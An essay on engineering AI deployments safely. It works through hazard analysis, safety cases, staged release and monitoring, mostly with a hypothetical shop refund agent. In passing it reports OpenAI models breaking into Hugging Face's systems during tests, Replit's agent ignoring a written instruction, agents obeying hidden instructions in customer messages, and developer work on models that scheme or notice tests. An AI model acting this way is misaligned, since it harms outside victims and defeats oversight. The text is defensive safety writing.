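Customer pressure mainly protects customers. The software firm's customer is the bank, which may be satisfied for years with a loan agent that wrongly refuses good applicants. In Tsoy's model, a firm that bears a quarter of the cost of its accidents chooses half the safety level it would choose if it bore the full cost. A firm that bears the full cost but estimates it at a quarter of its true value makes the same choice.

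The victim may also have no connection to the product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, says that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, while Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited. Hugging Face can afford lawyers and knows who attacked it, which may not be true of other victims.

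Many victims have less evidence than Moffatt, who could show exactly what the chatbot had told him and which page contradicted it. A refused loan applicant has only the refusal, and would need to prove that the agent made an error, that the error decided her case and that a particular company was at fault. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, identifies this as the main challenge in assigning liability, because many people's actions contribute to the harm. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, finds very few legal options for people wronged by unsafe AI products. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a car crash damages the manufacturer's reputation at once, whereas researchers still dispute which social harms social media feeds have caused, and competition has not made those companies careful.

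Liability and customer pressure work less well against rare disasters, even when everyone would know whom to blame. If skipping a precaution creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, a manager who stays five years has a 99.5% chance of never seeing one. Meanwhile, the savings make the manager look efficient. Customers can't tell from a firm's record whether it took the precaution. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 disaster-free years, added up across similar firms, to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below one in a thousand.

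Finally, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a software firm worth $50 million sells an agent with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but the firm can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $500,000. A $2 million safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth buying for society, but it would cost the firm more than it saves. Very large companies can pay more, but they can also do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the eventual bankruptcy of a large, careless company would be little consolation if it had already caused a catastrophe.

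*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, could guarantee victims some minimum compensation. Insurers could also charge less to companies that meet safety standards, which would give the $50 million firm a reason to buy the safeguard. But the premium would reflect the full $5 billion only if the policy covered that much, and the insurer would have to estimate a risk that has never produced a claim.

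## Engineering before release: hazard analysis, testing and safety cases

Insurance can give a firm a reason to buy a safeguard, but someone still has to work out which safeguard its system needs. Engineers in aviation, rail and the chemical industry try to do this before release. Safety depends on the whole system and the setting in which it is used, so a deployer that follows their example has to design the system to be safe and then show that the design works, rather than infer safety from the model's test scores.

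Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle its 2,000 refund requests a day, and the underlying model scores 99% on a test of customer-service tasks. At that rate the agent would get about 20 requests a day wrong. The score doesn't measure what those errors would cost, which depends on the payments the agent is able to make. One error could be ruinous if the agent can send any sum to any account. With the same model, 20 wrong payments would cost at most $2,000 if the payment system only allows refunds of up to $100 to the card the customer paid with.

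Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued for this approach. Her *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* recommends enforcing limits on how a system behaves rather than only making its components more reliable. Her presentation *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists reasons safety efforts disappoint: they start too late, aim at compliance, cover only the technical parts and assume that the system never changes. Starting early also saves money. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper on an AI system for tracking gas leaks, points out that late design changes are expensive.

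Even a skilled developer's tests can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. Because it found these failures by using the model, the episode is also a warning against expecting too much from analysis before release.

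### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by listing each part of a system, the ways it could fail, the likely causes and effects of each failure, and any check that would catch it. They then rate the severity of the effect, the frequency of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. They fix the failures with the highest products first, then rate them again to see whether the fixes were enough.

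For the refund agent, part of the table might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Misreads a photo of a damaged item | Shop pays when nothing is owed | 3 | 6 | 7 | 126 |
| Payment link | Drops before confirming a payment | Agent tries again and pays twice | 4 | 3 | 6 | 72 |
| Agent | Obeys an instruction hidden in a message | Thief empties the refund account | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

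The products are only a rough guide. A duplicate refund and an emptied account both score 72 here, so a sensible team would deal with very severe failures first, whatever their product.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best when each part can fail in only a few known ways. A valve can stick open or shut, but a language model can go wrong in too many ways to list. The method can also miss accidents in which every part works. For example, a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a refund, gets impatient and phones the shop. The agent and a clerk both issue the refund, because the order record updates only overnight. The customer is paid twice, even though the agent, the clerk and the database all worked as the shop intended.

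### STPA applied to a refund agent

Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover such cases. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the method treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of component failures.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. Here, the shop could lose money, or a customer could lose money the shop owes her. They then name the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the shop has paid out more on an order than it owes. Another is that a refund is overdue.

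Next they draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The managers set the refund policy. The agent and the clerks apply it by instructing the payment system to move the money. Order records, payment confirmations and complaints come back. The drawing already shows that the agent and the clerks can each pay the same refund, and that neither immediately learns what the other has done.

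To find unsafe control actions, the analysts ask whether each instruction could cause a hazard if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, stops it too soon or continues it for too long. For refunds, the main unsafe actions are paying when nothing is owed, not paying when a refund is owed, and paying twice.

Analysts then develop **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. They consider missing or late information as well as faults in the agent.

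Finally, analysts turn the results into requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that they can get many of these by inverting the hazards. For example, if the hazard is that the total paid exceeds what the shop owes, the requirement is that the total must never exceed that amount.

| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Design limit |
|---|---|---|
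| Paying when nothing is owed | The agent misreads a photo or obeys a hidden instruction | The payment system rejects any refund from the agent above $100 or to a different card |
| Not paying when a refund is owed | The agent mistakes a valid claim for fraud, or a request gets stuck | The agent can pay a claim or refer it to a clerk, but cannot refuse it; unsettled claims go to a clerk after three days |
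| Paying twice | The payment link drops, or a clerk has already paid | Before every payment, the payment system checks what anyone has already refunded on that order |

The payment system has to enforce these limits, since a written instruction did not stop Replit's agent.

The approval rule also has to fit the number of clerks. Suppose 10% of requests are invalid, and 10% of the valid ones exceed $100. Even a perfect agent would refer 380 requests a day (200 invalid and 180 large). At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 32 hours, the work of four or five people. If the shop assigns only two clerks, they will have less than two and a half minutes per case and may start approving requests without reading them. Lowering the limit to $50 would put less money at risk from the agent's errors but give the clerks even more to review.

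A limit on each payment doesn't prevent a large number of small losses, so the shop also needs a daily limit. If the agent normally pays the other 1,620 requests and the average refund is $30, it pays out about $48,600 a day, and the shop might set the limit at $60,000. But a product recall could push valid refunds above that, and the limit would then cause the other hazard, unpaid refunds. Once the limit is reached, further requests should go to the clerks, and a manager needs the authority to raise the limit.

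### Recent uses of STPA on AI

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to much more dangerous AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) took a scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case, listed the unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could arise. Mylius found causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends STPA as a supplement to model evaluations and emergency procedures, or as a check on what they cover. The results are encouraging, but the study covers only one scenario and does not test whether identifying these causes prevents accidents.

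*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* apply the method to cases where people lose control of an AI system. One requirement in the second paper is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The shop would therefore need to repeat the analysis whenever its supplier replaces the model or its engineers give the agent a new tool.

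*RL-STPA* adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Analysts have to reinterpret the original steps, which suit parts that engineers designed, because learned behaviour has no design specification to analyse.

### Acceptance testing on the deployer's own cases

The shop can use its hazard analysis to decide what to test. Connections rarely drop between a payment and its confirmation, so a few hundred past requests may not include a single example. The testers have to cut the connection at that point themselves and check that the agent doesn't pay again when it retries.

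To find errors of judgement, the shop can test the agent on past requests, which reflect the shop's products, customers and refund policy better than any general benchmark. The clerks who handled those requests made some mistakes, so two experienced people should first judge each case separately to establish the right answers.

An overall score would be a poor pass mark because 90% of requests are valid, so an agent that paid every request would score 90%. The shop needs a separate pass mark for each unsafe action. It also needs one for the share of requests the agent refers, since an agent that refers every request never makes a wrong payment but saves no work.

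Suppose the shop can accept an agent that pays 2% of invalid requests, which is four requests, or about $120, a day. The testers collect 600 past invalid requests. If the agent pays none of them, the testers can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than 0.5%. The shop can allow a few errors, but 12 (2% of 600) is too many, because an agent with a true error rate above 2% could easily make only 12 by luck. To rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence, the shop has to set the pass mark at six errors or fewer.

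Someone other than the project owner should set the test's pass mark, in writing, before the test. The owner has probably promised a launch date, so if the agent makes nine errors, the owner may excuse three of them by calling those cases ambiguous. A finance manager who has to account for wrong payments has less reason to excuse errors.

The rules should also cover retests. An agent that wrongly pays exactly 2% of invalid requests has less than a 5% chance of passing a single test, but over ten attempts with fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once is more than a third. If the team reuses the same 600 cases, it can adjust the agent until it handles them and learn little about how it handles others. The testers should limit the number of attempts and hold back some cases that the team never sees.

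### Claims, arguments and evidence

The manager who approves the release now has a list of hazards, a set of limits and some test results. A safety case explains why these are or aren't enough to justify releasing the system.

The main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to pay refunds of up to $100 at this shop, with its present staff. This rests on smaller claims that the agent will not pay twice, will rarely pay invalid requests and will not leave valid ones waiting, each of which needs evidence. The evidence on double payments is the payment system's settings and the tests with a cut connection. The evidence on invalid requests is the test on 600 past cases, together with reasons to expect that future requests will resemble them. If the shop has since started selling phones, which attract more fraud, the test result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

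A good safety case records such doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency procedure. Evidence that the company might not follow the procedure in a real emergency would defeat the claim that the test is representative. At the shop, evidence that the clerks approve everything would similarly undermine the claim that large refunds get a proper check.

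European railways have required safety cases for many years, and car standards require them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for frontier developers, who would have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal left out firms that build products on other companies' models, so it would not have covered the refund agent.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

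On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, rather than only before release. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

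The documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard: training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour, containment that keeps the model away from outside systems, and live monitoring. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether models recognise they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents, and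 OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run if a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case.

These rules give several people the power to stop a run, but all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI and may share its interest in finishing the model. The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

OpenAI has since extended the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to customers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

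OpenAI's leaders also want a common industry standard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose that companies show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this.

### The problem of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so confirmation bias may lead them to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson (2011) made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, long before anyone proposed safety cases for frontier AI. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep out of a safety case. A convincing case is very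 weak evidence of safety if the same people could have written an equally convincing one for an unsafe system.

Organisations can also produce a safety case instead of doing the work it should describe. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and criticised a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms, including that safety cases offer little guidance on building a good argument and handle uncertainty badly.

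Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept confirmation bias as a credible objection but reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They add that all safety activities could face the same questions. This is fair, since the shop might fill in its FMEA table with just as much wishful thinking, but it doesn't reduce the bias in safety cases.

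In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) replies that some of the engineers who certify civil aircraft designs for the American regulator work for the manufacturers. Ladkin asks why they don't show the same bias if it is such a big problem. The question is less persuasive now than it was in 2014, because after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation criticised the conflicts of interest of Boeing employees who acted for the regulator.

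A better reply is to have someone look for flaws in the safety case. OpenAI's dissent report does this inside the company, and outside reviewers can do it at less risk to themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review, of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developer. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" when they judged the argument against the rigour the deployment decision required. They attributed these to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. They also worried that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

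OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, partly to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to test specific claims, such as that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information from the published reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but complains that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

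### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

Hazard analysis, testing and safety cases all require expertise that an organisation may not have on staff. It could instead ask a language model to write the hazard analysis. Mylius suggests that a systematic method such as STPA would let language models do more of the experts' work.

Siddique (2026) warns in *The Competence Shadow* that using AI to help with hazard analysis can make the analysis worse. AI models have good knowledge of safety standards, but lack experience of how systems fail and judgement about particular settings. For example, an unexpected movement by a robot arm may be a minor problem in a supervised factory but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. The larger worry is that the AI's list of hazards may narrow the thinking of the engineer who reviews it. She may start to think in its categories, spend her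 time checking its entries rather than looking for other hazards, and doubt any that the AI didn't mention. Her manager may also give her less time because the AI works so quickly.

Siddique expresses this in a formula. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If her review were unaffected by the AI's list, she would find 85% of what the AI missed, and together they would find about 95%. The four effects reduce her 85% to

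0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 9%.

The four multipliers stand for narrower thinking, attention spent on checking, self-doubt and lost time. The final list then contains 65% + 0.35 × 9% ≈ 68% of the hazards, fewer than she would have found alone. To match her 85%, the AI would have to find about 84% by itself. (Siddique gives 74%, but this doesn't follow from the formula.)

Siddique compares four ways of working:

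| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI writes the list, engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI only formats and cross-checks it | 84% |
| Engineer writes the list, AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are theoretical, based on multipliers that Siddique chose as plausible illustrations. Siddique has not measured them in safety engineering and calls for experiments to do so. The comparison is also uneven. The 88% depends on having three engineers, and the same formula would give 88% if they worked without the AI. The 90% assumes that the engineer has as much time as before. If a tighter schedule cuts what she finds by more than about 8%, the advantage over working alone disappears.

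Siddique's data come from other researchers' studies. Diemert and Weber found something useful in 64% of a language model's responses to hazard-analysis questions. Qi and colleagues had four leading models analyse industrial processes, and only 19% to 37% of the resulting scenarios were valid. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Some of these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may well do better. The nearest evidence for the shadow itself is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The participants were not safety engineers, so the size of the effect in hazard analysis is unknown.

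The theory also assumes a skilled engineer whose thinking the AI can impair. If nobody at the shop could find more than 30% of the hazards alone, reviewing the AI's list would raise the total to 66% under Siddique's formula. AI assistance may therefore help most where expertise is scarcest. But the formula doesn't account for false entries, and a shop without an expert will struggle to tell which of the AI's scenarios are valid.

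An easy precaution is for a refund clerk and the AI to each list the hazards before seeing the other's list. The combined list then includes everything either of them found. The AI might list hidden instructions, while the clerk knows that impatient customers phone the shop after using the chat.

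## Engineering in operation: staged release, monitoring and learning from incidents

Even the combined list from the clerk and the AI will leave out some hazards, and tests on past requests can't show how customers will behave once an agent answers them. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs, because some appear only when the software is running for real users. The shop should assume the same of its refund agent and plan to find the remaining faults while they can do little harm.

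### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives real requests and records what it would do, but the clerks make every decision. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 requests a day and wants to show that the agent wrongly pays fewer than one in 1,000, or two a day. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3,000 checked requests without a wrong payment, which takes a day and a half.

The checking takes little extra work because the clerks are deciding the same requests anyway. If they and the agent disagree on 5% of the 3,000, a third person has 150 cases to judge. But nobody will notice when a clerk and the agent make the same mistake, such as accepting the same forged receipt, so the shop should also re-examine some of the cases on which they agree.

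Requiring a perfect record can rule out an agent that is good enough. An agent that wrongly pays one request in 2,000 has half the error rate the shop is willing to accept, yet it has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a wrong payment. If the shop allows one wrong payment, it needs about 4,750 requests to support the same claim, and the extra requests take less than a day.

A day and a half is also too short to show how requests vary over the week and the year. If the shop starts on a Tuesday morning, its 3,000 requests will include none from a weekend or from the January rush to return unwanted presents. Two weeks would give it 28,000 requests and cover the weekly pattern, but not the yearly one.

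Shadow running can't show what happens when the agent acts, however long the trial lasts. The agent makes no payments, so the shop can't find out whether it would pay twice if the connection dropped. If the agent would have asked a customer for a second photo, nobody learns what she would have sent. Fraudsters have no reason to look for weaknesses in an agent that can't give them money. Clerks are still making the decisions on their own, so the shop also can't learn how carefully they will check the agent's work later.

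### Staged release

The shop therefore has to let the agent pay some real refunds, and it can start with a small share of them. Engineers often call this first stage a canary. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, it requires a way to apply the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a release process that uses that judgement. Without such a process, a company could start the second stage on schedule even after seeing the first go badly.

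The table shows how quickly each stage produces 3,000 requests. The last column applies if the agent is much worse than the shop believes and wrongly pays one request in 100.

| Stage | Requests a day | Days to reach 3,000 | Wrong payments in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1% of requests | 20 | 150 | 1.4 |
| 10% of requests | 200 | 15 | 14 |
| All requests | 2,000 | 1.5 | 140 |

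A full release produces evidence as fast as shadow running, but every error affects the shop. A small stage limits how many errors occur before somebody notices, although the error rate per request stays the same. That limit is especially important if the shop audits its payments once a week. New Relic's *canary deploys best practices* reports a Google engineer's description of the trade-off: a slower rollout gives better data but delays the release, and a larger first stage represents the users better but does more damage if the release is bad.

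A shop in a hurry can reasonably object to the 150 days, because for ordinary errors the wait costs far more than it could save. Suppose clerks cost $20 an hour and spend five minutes on each request. An agent that handles 1,620 requests a day by itself then saves $2,700 a day. Running it on only 1% of requests for 150 days would cost the shop about $400,000 in lost savings, while running it on 10% for 15 days would cost about $36,000. At full release, even the bad agent in the table would lose the shop only $600 a day, by paying 20 invalid requests at $30 each.

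The better argument for a small first stage is that it limits large or irreversible losses. At full release, the agent needs a daily limit of about $60,000 to pay the valid claims. At 1% release, it pays out about $486 a day, so a $1,000 limit is ample, and a thief who gained control of the agent could take at most $1,000 a day.

A sensible compromise might be two weeks of shadow running, a week at 1% and 15 days at 10%, which makes 36 days in all. The week at 1% covers only 140 requests, so even if none fail, the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 2%, but that is enough to reveal common faults in the payment link or in the agent's conversations with customers. The 28,000 shadow requests can't replace the 10% stage, because none of them tested whether the agent pays twice.

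While the agent handles 10% of requests, the shop can compare its results with the clerks' results on the other 90%. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes Google's automated service for such comparisons, which checks whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one but doesn't try to establish whether either is healthy. If wrong payments double for both the agent and the clerks during a product recall, the agent probably isn't the cause. But if the clerks were already missing a lot of fraud, an agent that misses just as much would pass the comparison, so the shop also needs a fixed limit.

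### Stop conditions and rollback

Before the stage begins, the shop should decide what would make it stop, just as it set its pass mark before the acceptance test. Suppose two clerks check all of the agent's decisions during the 15 days at 10%. An agent that wrongly pays one request in 1,000 will make three wrong payments on average. If the shop stops at the seventh wrong payment, it has about a 3% chance of stopping such an agent through bad luck. An agent five times worse will reach seven in about a week. If the agent makes a few errors but fewer than seven, the shop can stay at 10% and collect more cases.

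Other events should stop the release the first time they happen, even if the error rate is low. If the agent refunds a card other than the one charged, or pays the same refund twice, the payment system's limits have failed.

Rollback means returning to the version or procedure that worked before. It limits how long a fault lasts, but it doesn't recover money that has already gone to the wrong person. It also requires the old procedure to be available. Handling 2,000 requests a day by hand takes about 167 hours of work, or 21 clerks. If the shop has kept only the five clerks it needs for referrals, they can handle 480 requests a day, and the backlog will grow by about 1,500 a day once the agent is off. A manager will then be reluctant to switch it off. The shop should keep its clerks until the later stages are over, or prepare a more limited version of the agent as a fallback, perhaps one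 that pays only refunds below $20.

### Error budgets

After full release, the shop can use an error budget, the number of failures it will tolerate over a set period. At one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, the four-week budget is 56 wrong payments. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that exceeds its four-week budget halts changes and releases. Real Python's *error budget* notes that the policy exempts security fixes and the most urgent problems. Google says the halt is meant to give teams permission to focus on reliability, not to punish them.

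Teams can also act before the budget runs out. In a worked example from Google Cloud, automatic alerts first warn the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. If the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause, the reliability engineers block further releases.

The method works better for a website, where new releases cause many of the failures, than for the refund agent. A freeze on changes would stop the shop from raising the agent's $100 limit or giving it a new tool, but the agent would keep making payments. If wrong payments are rising because fraudsters have found a trick, the shop also has to move the agent back to 10% or switch it off. An error budget also counts every failure equally, so 56 wrong payments of $30, totalling $1,680, use up 56 times as much of the budget as a thief taking $60,000 in one transaction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll,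 Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a more general distinction between reliability engineers, who accept "the right amount" of failure, and safety engineers, who try to avoid certain losses altogether.

Kroll and colleagues also explain why error budgets work in companies that like to release quickly. They think the budget moves the politics of the argument between reliability engineers and product developers earlier, whereas Google's textbook on the subject claims that it removes the politics. Leaders commit themselves to reliability before they know which product a freeze will delay. They can usually still override the freeze, but they have to explain the decision in a written review. This could help a company that understands a risk but would otherwise give in to competitive pressure on launch day, if its leaders are willing to make the commitment.

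### Failures that nobody reports

Stop conditions and budgets depend on somebody counting the failures. If the shop relies on complaints, it will hear about nearly every missing refund and hardly any wrong payments, because customers will complain about not getting $30 they are owed but probably won't report being paid $30 by mistake. The shop may then respond by making the agent more generous.

A random sample corrects for this. One clerk can check about 100 of the 1,620 daily payments. If two payments a day were wrong, the clerk would find one about every eight days. If the number jumped to 20 a day, the clerk would find more than one a day, and the shop would know within a week that something had changed.

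Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures in deployed AI are hard to see because the outputs look plausible, the causes are spread over several parts of the system, and the risk builds up gradually. Most importantly, the failures can weaken the checks that would have caught them. For example, a clerk who has seen 500 correct recommendations from the agent may stop opening the customers' photos. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies, which can stay hidden until a serious case exposes it.

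If the clerks approve 98% of what the agent recommends, the agent may be very good or the clerks may have stopped checking. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors to find out. The shop could add 50 invalid claims to the clerks' queue, each with a recommendation to pay, and block any payment on them. If the clerks reject 45, the review is working, but if they reject only ten, the shop has been relying on a review that misses most errors. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend recording how long each review takes, how often reviewers overrule the system and how quickly the organisation recovers from an error.

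### Near misses, blame and the authority to stop

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction, and the agent tries to send $5,000 to a stranger's card. The payment system rejects the payment. The shop has lost nothing, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the limit works. But the attempt also shows that the agent obeys hidden instructions, so the thief would have got the money if he had instead asked for $90 on an order of his own.

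High-reliability organisations are those that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to Kroll and colleagues, they tend to treat near misses and small irregularities as information about the system, value maintenance as well as new features, and have people check each other's work. Everyone has some responsibility for safety, but it is clear who makes each decision. Extra checks can also cause problems, as at the shop, where the clerk and the agent can both refund the same order.

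Near-miss counts are hard to interpret. If one branch reports forty in a month and another reports two, the second may be safer, or its staff may have learned to keep quiet. Staff are more likely to report if they don't expect punishment, which is one reason high-reliability organisations look for causes before assigning blame. If a clerk approves a fraudulent refund because the shop gave her only two minutes to check it, dismissing her leaves the next clerk with the same two minutes and less inclined to admit a mistake.

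Kroll and colleagues give a much graver example from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although people who monitor automation without controlling it are known to lose attention. The driver may still have been at fault, but a company that relies on someone in that position needs to ask whether anyone could do the job.

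People can also report a danger and be ignored. A Silicon Valley Bank stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. NASA and its contractor had come to accept a known problem as normal because earlier flights had survived it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

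In both cases the organisation had people with the right expertise, so hiring more of them would not have been enough. Appointing a devil's advocate also has limited effect when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality, according to experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite. They argue that it matters more whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. The shop could let any clerk switch the agent off and require the finance manager's approval to switch it back on. A false alarm would then cost the shop up to $2,700 a day in clerks' time.

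All this is plausible, but research on high-reliability organisations has a weakness. If researchers choose organisations because they have few accidents and then list what those organisations do, they can't tell which practices prevent accidents, because some organisations with bad records may do the same things.

### Evidence from surgical checklists

Surgery provides a better test, because hospitals record deaths and thousands of hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist within a few years. The team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of the sponges.

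*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patients at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist and another afterwards. The study followed a provincial requirement that hospitals publish how often they used one.

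| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Only the first study's two falls were statistically significant. The Ontario result doesn't show that checklists are useless, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the small fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 64 lives in three months. But the result does rule out that the checklist roughly halved deaths in Ontario, as it seemed to in the first study.

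One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals completed the form without changing how their teams worked. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard, whose editorial appeared with the study, considered such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, researchers found that staff had fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Patients with a complete checklist were much less likely to die, but Urbach and colleagues think much of that difference comes from which patients got one. For example, a team may skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

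The first eight hospitals also had much more help. Each had a local investigator in charge, support from its administration, and training that included a visit from the researchers. Before introducing the checklist, the local investigators learned where their hospitals were falling short. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme, but the province didn't require formal team training.

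The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and people often work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them. At one hospital, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have improved communication in ways the six steps don't capture, or something else may have changed.

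Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. In the first study, too, the fall in the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries (from 0.9% to 0.6%) was not statistically significant. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients was higher to begin with, at 1.71%, and fell only to 1.58%.

Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist reduced adverse events after surgery inconsistently. The most encouraging large study is from Scotland, where *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in health care is a less likely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part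 of a national safety programme, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

A checklist probably helps when a team uses it to change how it works, but requiring hospitals to report that they use one doesn't ensure that they actually use it. The same could easily happen with AI. A regulator could require staged release, and a company could run every stage, file every report and move on whatever the results. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can also become a ritual, and they consider it an open question whether the documents now common in AI development reduce risk.

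### Evidence from AI deployments

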